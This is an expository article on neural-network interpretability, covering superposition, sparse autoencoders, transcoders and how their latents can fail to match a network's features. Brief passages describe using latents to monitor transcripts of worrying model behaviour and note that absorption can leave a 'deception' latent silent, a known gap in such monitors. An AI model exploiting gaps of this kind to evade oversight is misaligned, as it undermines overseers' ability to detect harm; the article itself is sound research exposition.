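# Translating the learned features of neural networks into propositions

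## Activations, concepts and propositions

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until its outputs are good enough. While it processes an input, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers whose meanings nobody chose in advance. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what these numbers mean. Researchers split the lists into components called features, give the features short names and, more recently, train language models to describe the lists in whole sentences. A sentence such as "the bridge is red" is true or false, unlike a name such as "bridge". Anyone who offers that sentence as a translation of a list of numbers needs to explain what makes it the right one.

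### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the dominant design is the transformer. A transformer first looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, so "bank" begins with the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. A stack of layers then revises these vectors using the context.

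In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token position to another. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", they can copy information about "class" to the position of "it". The layer's multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

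An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer and one token position for one input. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

The usual picture of how these vectors develop comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result, so that after two layers the vector at a given position is

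h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the starting vector, a₁ and a₂ are the contributions of attention, and m₁ and m₂ those of the MLPs. This running total is the residual stream. It does no computing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it, and whatever one layer adds stays available until a later layer cancels it. That makes it a natural place to look for what the network has worked out so far. It is also crowded. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons (single computing units) as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model about a hundred neurons have contributed for every dimension they share.

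### Features as directions

Translation would be easy if each number had one meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an ideal neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its activation. Some neurons come close to this, but they seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. There is even less reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to have their own meanings, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

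Researchers therefore look at directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a network represents a feature, such as a text's being in French, as a direction in activation space, the space of all possible activations. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which each φ is the fixed direction of one feature and each α is that feature's strength in the present input. If this is right, measuring a feature is simple: project the activation onto the direction. So is changing it: add more of the direction, or subtract some. A well-known case is a direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening it steers the model into writing about the bridge.

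The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the counterexamples, including the days of the week, which two language models represent around a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a specific model, a place in that model, a feature and a dataset.

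Researchers trained a small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello, then trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to recover the board from its activations. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent. The activations represented the board in different terms from the ones the researchers first tried, so a translator who used only "black" and "white" would have underestimated how well the model represented it.

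Some features may also have no human term. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they deliberately do not require that people have a word for it.

### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles to each other. If the directions were exactly at right angles, a network could hold no more features than it has dimensions. Superposition works if few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition that active features are far fewer than neurons, and neurons are far fewer than features.

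Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in very small networks. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90 per cent of inputs, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

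This arrangement causes interference between features. Suppose one feature in the pentagon is active at strength 1. Projecting the activation onto that feature's own direction gives 1. Projecting it onto either neighbouring direction, 72 degrees away, gives about 0.31, as though the neighbour were weakly active. Projecting it onto either of the other two directions gives about −0.81, which the toy network removes by replacing negative numbers with zero. A network can still work despite errors like these as long as most features are inactive most of the time.

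Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k out of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store all m features and read each one off by projection, within a chosen margin of error. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also proved that this linear reading requires more dimensions than more elaborate decoding, which needs only about k log(m/k).

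The same paper distinguishes the direction in which a network writes a feature from the direction that best reads it, since "a feature's direction" can mean either. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). These directions overlap heavily, but a probe along (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while a probe along (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". A feature's writing and reading directions can therefore differ, so a translator has to know which one they are working with.

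Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but these can also arise when a network has more neurons than it needs. Most researchers work as if the hypothesis were true and try to recover the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary.

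### What a translation would have to produce

Suppose a tool correctly recovers a list of active concepts and their strengths. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2025) calls this kind of analysis conceptual interpretability and argues that it is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Adding *not* to the list would help only a little, because a list does not show what the *not* applies to.

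A proposition is something that can be true or false. On one standard view, it consists of concepts in a definite arrangement. It is not tied to any one wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who could say "La terra si muove" to express the same belief that an English speaker expresses with "the earth moves". This makes translation a little easier, because the translator only has to find a sentence that is true under the same conditions as the network's state, not English words inside the network. Chalmers also wants to include representations that are more like maps than sentences, provided they can be right or wrong about the world.

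Identifying a proposition still doesn't specify the system's attitude toward it. Believing that the earth moves, wanting it to move and supposing for the sake of argument that it moves are three propositional attitudes to the same proposition. Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. Chalmers gives the example of a system that represents lenders as often refusing loans to some demographic group, which may be accurate social knowledge if the system believes it but is discrimination if the system has it as a goal.

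Whether a network can have beliefs or desires at all is disputed. Chalmers avoids much of this dispute with his notion of generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat has them in a very simple form, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that inferring beliefs and desires from internal states is too fragile a method, and that interpretability should rest on behaviour.

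A dispositional attitude is inactive but ready for use, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent attitude is active, like judging at this moment that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers places a neural network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. A tool that reads activations can therefore recover, at best, what is active while the network processes a given text. If it finds nothing about Paris, that is no evidence that the network lacks the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

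Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, which means keeping a running record of all of a system's propositional attitudes, or at least the most important ones. His toy log for a chess player records, in order, the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log is probably impossible, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Restricting the log to occurrent attitudes could keep it finite. The idea descends from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 asked how one could get from complete physical knowledge of a man called Karl to what Karl believes, desires and means. Researchers have a head start with AI systems because they have nearly all the physical facts, which nobody has for Karl. Still, Chalmers wrote that no broad and reliable technique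 yet existed, and he expected the work to take decades.

### Three kinds of sentence

Tools that put activations into words do not all make the same sort of claim, and the wording often hides which sort it is. Take a model that has just processed "The keys to the cabinet" and must choose between "is" and "are". A tool might output any of these:

- "This unit responds to plural subjects." This is a trigger sentence, about which text makes a unit respond.
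- "The network represents the subject as plural." This is a content sentence, about what the network represents.
- "The network is using the plural subject to choose 'are'." This is a use sentence, about what the network is doing with the representation.

A trigger sentence is the easiest to check: run more text through the network and see when the unit responds.

A content sentence requires more than a trigger sentence does. Millière and Buckner report that philosophical theories of representation have converged on two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing it represents, which a probe can test, and the system must use that information, which can be tested only by intervening. If erasing the information about grammatical number makes the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was relying on it. It must also be possible for a representation to be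 wrong. Suppose the subject is singular, the model outputs a plural verb, the probe reads "plural", and pushing the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb. This is fair evidence that the network misrepresented the subject. "The network represents the subject as plural" is then true, even though the subject is singular. A trigger sentence cannot describe such an error, because if a unit labelled "plural" responds to a singular noun, that response is only an exception to the label.

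Sentences about use depend most on intervention. Sentences about attitudes belong with them, since calling a represented outcome a goal is a claim about how it guides what the system does. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, described in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), shows that a representation's content does not determine how the model uses it. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, the experimenters replaced an internal representation of "Spanish" with one of "French". The model then named French as the language of the passage and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the old currency, but it continued writing in Spanish. Someone told that "the network represents the passage as French" could predict these answers but would wrongly expect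 the model to continue in French.

Even a one-word label can be ambiguous in this way. Researchers found a unit in Claude 3 Sonnet that they named "sycophancy". The word could mean that the unit responds to flattering text, that the network represents somebody as a flatterer, or that the network is flattering the user. Chalmers points out that a system can flatter the user without having the concept of sycophancy.

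### From vector to sentence

Suppose a network is partway through a story in which someone puts a key in a chest. A researcher picks a layer and a token position and records the activation, which may be several thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a short list of directions, each with a strength. A person or a language model labels each direction, say "keys" and "containers", and tests the labels on new text and by intervention. The labels don't specify what is inside what. To get the proposition that the key is in the chest, the researcher must also find the binding, which is whatever in the activation marks the key as the thing inside and the chest as the thing around it. The researcher then needs evidence about how the network uses the proposition to tell whether the network treats it as a fact of the story, a character's mistake or a state of affairs to bring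 about.

A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes text about it. It goes from activation to proposition in one step, which saves a lot of work but leaves no intermediate labels or bindings to inspect, so only the finished sentence can be checked. More than one sentence may also fit the evidence equally well.

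## How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

The slower route from an activation to a sentence starts with a dictionary, a long, fixed list of directions in activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns this list from examples, along with a rule for picking the few entries that rebuild a given activation. Each entry is called a latent. The founding papers call latents "features", but a latent is part of the SAE and may not match a feature of the network.

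### The method step by step

The researcher chooses one place in the network, runs a large amount of text through the network and records the activations at that place. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) recorded 8 billion activations, each a list of 512 numbers, from the MLP of a one-layer transformer.

The SAE's first half, the encoder, turns an activation h into a much longer list f, the code:

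f = ReLU(Eh + b)

E is a learned matrix with one row per latent, b is a list of learned biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder projects the activation onto each latent's reading direction, given by its row of E, then adds the latent's bias and keeps the result if it is positive. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the code had 4,096 entries, eight times as many as the activation, and most of them were zero on any one input.

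The second half, the decoder, tries to get the activation back by adding up the dictionary's directions in the proportions that the code specifies:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here c is another learned bias and each d is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts E, b, c and all the d's, a little at a time, to make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, called the L1 penalty when it is a sum of strengths. The constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The usual way to prevent this is to fix the length of each d at 1.

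This objective does not reward readability or truth, since it contains no words, no human concepts and no measure of what the network later does with the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovering the true structure as a separate goal from doing well on the objective. The hope that the two go together rests on superposition. If each activation is a sum of a few of the network's own directions, then rebuilding it from those directions should score well on the objective.

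A sparse autoencoder can meet its training objective without finding the features the network uses. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary, with directions packed so densely that one latent is enough to reconstruct any activation. Its reconstruction and sparsity would be perfect, but it would reveal nothing about the network. The objective also ignores what the network later computes from the activations, which has one advantage. Bricken and colleagues noted that a latent's effects on the network's output can serve as an independent check, because they are not used in training.

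### Three directions in two dimensions

A small example shows what the encoder has to cope with. Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

A simple encoder projects the activation onto each dictionary direction and sets negative results to zero. The encoder that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* works this way when its biases are set to zero. They made the encoder's reading directions equal to the dictionary directions because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it.

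If only the second feature is active, at strength 2, the activation is 2d₂ = (−1, 1.732). The three projections are −1, 2 and −1, so the code is (0, 2, 0) and the decoder returns exactly 2d₂.

If the first and second features are both active at strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.433), which has the right direction but half the length. The code (1, 1, 0) would rebuild the activation exactly.

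The two active features interfere with each other because d₁ · d₂ is −0.5, so each lowers the other's reading by half a unit. This did no harm when only one feature was active, because the negative readings were on latents that should have been at zero anyway.

Training can repair some of this if the encoder can learn its own reading directions. Suppose the first two features often occur together and the third always occurs alone. Reading directions (1, 0.577) for the first latent and (0, 1.155) for the second then give the correct code for either feature alone and (1, 1, 0) for the pair. But they fail on d₁ + d₃, a combination absent from the training data, for which the encoder returns (0, 0, 0.5) and misses the first feature.

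A method that searched for the best code for each activation separately would get every pair right. It would still need the sparsity penalty, because the three directions sum to zero and (2, 2, 1) therefore rebuilds d₁ + d₂ just as well as (1, 1, 0). With thousands of latents, such a search takes a great deal of computation, and the exact problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic search methods but chose the weaker SAE, because it scales to billions of activations and because a stronger method might recover information that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like one of the network's own MLP layers, so the network can plausibly access whatever the encoder recovers. This argument is sensible, but it means accepting errors like the half-length reconstruction.

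Directions less than 90 degrees apart cause the opposite error, such as the false readings of 0.31 in the pentagon of *Toy Models of Superposition*. ReLU doesn't remove them because they are positive. A bias of −0.31 would remove them, but would also reduce the true reading from 1 to 0.69. A threshold that sets every reading below 0.4 to zero and leaves the others unchanged gives 1 for the active feature and 0 for its neighbours.

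### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their one-layer model. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Arabic script accounted for 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron was this specific to Arabic script, and the neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. To see how much the 4,096-latent dictionary captured, the researchers replaced the MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstructions of them. The model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP normally provides.

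Cunningham and colleagues got similar results at about the same time on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. One of their latents responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that follows in words like "let's".

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then in commercial use. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was at least 0.65. FVE is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the mean activation, so the reconstructions missed up to 35% of the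 variance.

The Golden Gate Bridge direction is a latent in the largest of these dictionaries. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and weaker ones were on other bridges and monuments. It responded to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes about, but ten times the maximum is far outside the range seen in ordinary use.

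Even a very large dictionary is incomplete. In the same study, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. They estimated that a dictionary needs around a billion working latents before it includes one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Several latents together can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, but someone who translates activations by looking up latents one at a time would miss it.

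About 65 per cent of the 34 million latents were dead, meaning never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, largely solved this problem. They set each latent's reading direction equal to its dictionary direction at the start of training, and added a term to the objective that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7 per cent of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 were dead.

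Gao and colleagues also showed how much a score depends on its baseline. Their largest dictionary scored 98.2 per cent when its reconstructions were substituted into GPT-4. This score, much like Bricken and colleagues' 79 per cent, compares the damage from the substitution with the damage from setting the activations to zero. But zeroing a residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. By another measure, GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

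### Choosing which latents stay active

The L1 penalty is meant to keep the number of active latents small, but it also reduces the strength of every latent that is rightly active, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent should have strength 2. The SAE minimises (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, the latent's strength is 1.8.

A TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work, avoids this by dropping the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero, and training minimises reconstruction error alone. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK for this reason. Results still depend heavily on k. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data made from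 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of them with k at 20 but only 23.4 per cent with k at 50.

TopK also uses the same number of latents for every activation, regardless of how much there is to describe. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the n × k largest entries across a batch of n activations, so the number of latents can vary between activations. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that the code for one text doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch. Their SAE used one latent for some activations and more than 80 for others. The activations with the fewest latents came mostly from the marker that opens every text, where the model has nothing to represent yet. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models they tested.

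Another approach is to learn a separate threshold for each latent. The JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, uses the rule

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

where z is the encoder's reading and θ is the latent's threshold. This is the remedy for the false readings in the pentagon. The penalty is on the number of active latents, known as L0, rather than on their strengths, so there is no shrinkage. The difficulty is in training. Moving a threshold by a tiny amount usually changes nothing for a given activation, which leaves the training procedure with no slope to follow. The average over many activations does change smoothly, though, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the readings that fall close to the threshold.

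JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU SAEs at every setting, but JumpReLU SAEs did less damage to the model's predictions when more than 16 latents were active per token. The two measures can disagree because some parts of an activation affect the model's output more than others.

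None of these changes addresses a problem that gets worse as dictionaries grow. An SAE can save on active latents by replacing a general latent with specialised ones, or by leaving gaps in it, such as a latent for female names that ignores "Lily" because "Lily" has a latent to itself. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, counter this by training dictionaries of several sizes inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors for each size:

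‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥₙ‖²

Here ĥ₁ uses only the first and smallest group of latents, ĥ₂ uses the first two groups, and so on up to the full dictionary. Because the first group must reconstruct activations on its own, training favours general directions in that group, and later groups can specialise. In a test on artificial data with known parent and child features, an ordinary SAE's parent latent was inactive whenever a child was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latent stayed active. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than ordinary ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the gaps and splits as greatly reduced but still present.

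### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one place, and leaves open how the network got from one set of active latents to the next. A transcoder is a near relative that imitates a component. It takes the input of an MLP, encodes it into a sparse code, and tries to produce the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to minimise

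‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where x is the MLP's input and TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The only change from the SAE objective is the target.

This makes it possible to trace a computation from latent to latent. An earlier latent's direct contribution to a later one at the same token is its strength multiplied by the overlap between its writing direction and the later latent's reading direction. Only the strength depends on the input, so a researcher can compute the overlap once from the weights. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, a researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames activated a later latent in one sentence without knowing whether it does so in general.

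Researchers can also use the weights to guess what a latent responds to before looking at any text. For one latent in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it would directly activate the latent. The top tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", all pieces of eastern European surnames. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents, a gap too small to favour either.

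Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found many latents whose reading and writing directions both closely matched those of one neuron. This complicates the aim of replacing neurons with transcoder latents as the unit of analysis. These neuron-like latents were a minority of the dictionary and there were few in early layers, but in late layers they typically accounted for about half or more of all latent activity. They were usually active on about a third as many tokens as the matching neuron, so they behaved roughly like that neuron with a higher threshold.

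Templeton and colleagues had found almost no such overlap in Claude 3 Sonnet, where 82 per cent of the latents they sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. The two findings are compatible because Templeton and colleagues studied SAE latents in the residual stream at the middle of a different model. Transcoders still do some things that neurons don't. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units specific to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was active on the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with close to none for the best neuron. However, a model running on only its most active neurons, with a small learned correction, matched the original model's predictions better than one running on transcoders. Some of what a transcoder adds therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

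### The dictionaries in use in 2026

Training a large dictionary is expensive, so most researchers use one that someone else has released. The 13 transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared are for open models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They include the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One that they examined closely has about 262,000 latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced circuits using transcoders with 163,840 latents per layer. Gao and colleagues released a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and an online viewer for their GPT-4 dictionary.

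In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) tested whether GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B still predict text acceptably when they run on reconstructions from existing SAEs. The reconstructions preserved enough information to guarantee, with high probability, that the original models do better than uniform guessing over the vocabulary. This is a weak guarantee, and in Llama-3-8B it was much easier to obtain in late layers than in early ones.

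Anthropic uses SAEs on its own current models, mainly to investigate transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers look for latents that are active in such a transcript and then use them to monitor other transcripts. The number of activations is a problem, because even a short transcript can produce thousands, many of them about syntax or particular words.

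One experimental remedy is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and train the SAE on the averages. The researchers tried this on an open Qwen model, using a conversation in which an assistant named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. In a wider test, a language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But when it had to identify the right turn among ten from the latents alone, it was correct 74 per cent of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95 per cent with the ordinary one, whose latents often revealed specific words.

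## Whether the dictionary matches the network's own features

People label latents to learn about the network. This works only if a latent matches something the network uses, which a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee. Researchers now know of several ways the match fails, which the usual scores often don't detect.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with specialised ones. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a larger dictionary split a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

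In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting with a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. In one of the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with "L". This split does little harm because a researcher can find both latents and use them together.

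Gaps like the one at "Lily" in the latent for female names are called absorption, and they do more damage. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, one latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It was inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe could detect the initial S from the activation. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 means parallel, 0 means at right angles). That is about a fifth of the similarity for the "starts with S" latent, but the "short" latent was about five times as strong on this word, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

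The researchers then removed latents one at a time. Removing the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other. When they first took the probe's direction out of that latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the initial S that was inside a latent anyone would label "short".

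The sparsity penalty explains why a latent for "starts with S" can fail to activate on "short". Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then p + c. Two separate latents rebuild it with strengths of 1 and 1, at a penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty per unit of strength. A single latent with direction (p + c)/√2 and strength √2 rebuilds it equally well at a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent must then stay at zero for "short", or the reconstruction would include p twice.

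Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the more general feature's latent switched off whenever the specific feature was present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it includes only cases where one latent takes over completely.

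An inactive latent therefore doesn't show that the information is absent. This matters most to someone who wants to rule something out, for example by checking that a latent labelled "deception" stays at zero.

Rewording a text can also make a latent drop out. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave TopK SAEs for GPT-2 a text and then a paraphrase of it. For rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activations, the chance that a latent active on the original was also active on the paraphrase fell from 0.645 with k at 32 to 0.497 with k at 128, even though reconstruction improved. With a higher k, more latents lie close to the cutoff between those TopK keeps and those it drops, so a slight change in the activation can push a latent below it. Some of these latents may respond to wording that the paraphrase changed, in which case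 they should drop out. But the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 per cent of the time and those farthest from it 0.6 per cent, so much of the loss seems to come from the selection rule.

Absorption also interferes with attempts to infer a hierarchy of concepts from a dictionary. If "tennis" is above "tennis racket" in the hierarchy, "tennis" should be active whenever "tennis racket" is, and their strengths should tend to rise together. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measured whether requirements like these held in SAEs trained on image data, including designs meant to produce hierarchies. The latents were usually a reasonable starting point for a hierarchy, but none of the approaches avoided absorption. Sometimes the general latent switched off when a specific one was active, and in a softer form of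 absorption it stayed on but weakened as the specific one grew stronger. A researcher who infers the hierarchy from which latents are active together will therefore miss some of the links.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

If SAEs found the network's own units, dictionaries of different sizes should agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

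One test of completeness was to add latents from a dictionary of 1,536 for GPT-2 small, one at a time, to a dictionary of 768 for the same layer. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing something. The 657 latents with no close match in the smaller dictionary (a cosine similarity below 0.7) usually improved it. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. Latents with a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the combined dictionary counted the same information twice.

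Larger dictionaries can combine features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents could cover them, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine can have one latent for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty is lower with the nine latents, even though they add no information.

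Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 entries, using about four for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

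This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence about what the network's units are. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the meta-SAE has its own sparsity constraint. A network could also use "Einstein" as a unit even if the direction for "Einstein" overlaps with the one for "scientist". The evidence against a canonical dictionary size is stronger, because small dictionaries omit information and large ones combine it.

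Even dictionaries of the same size differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Only 30 per cent of the latents had counterparts across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested which latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Training for longer reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.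 In SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, under 1 per cent of latents were unstable, but these SAEs reconstructed activations less well.

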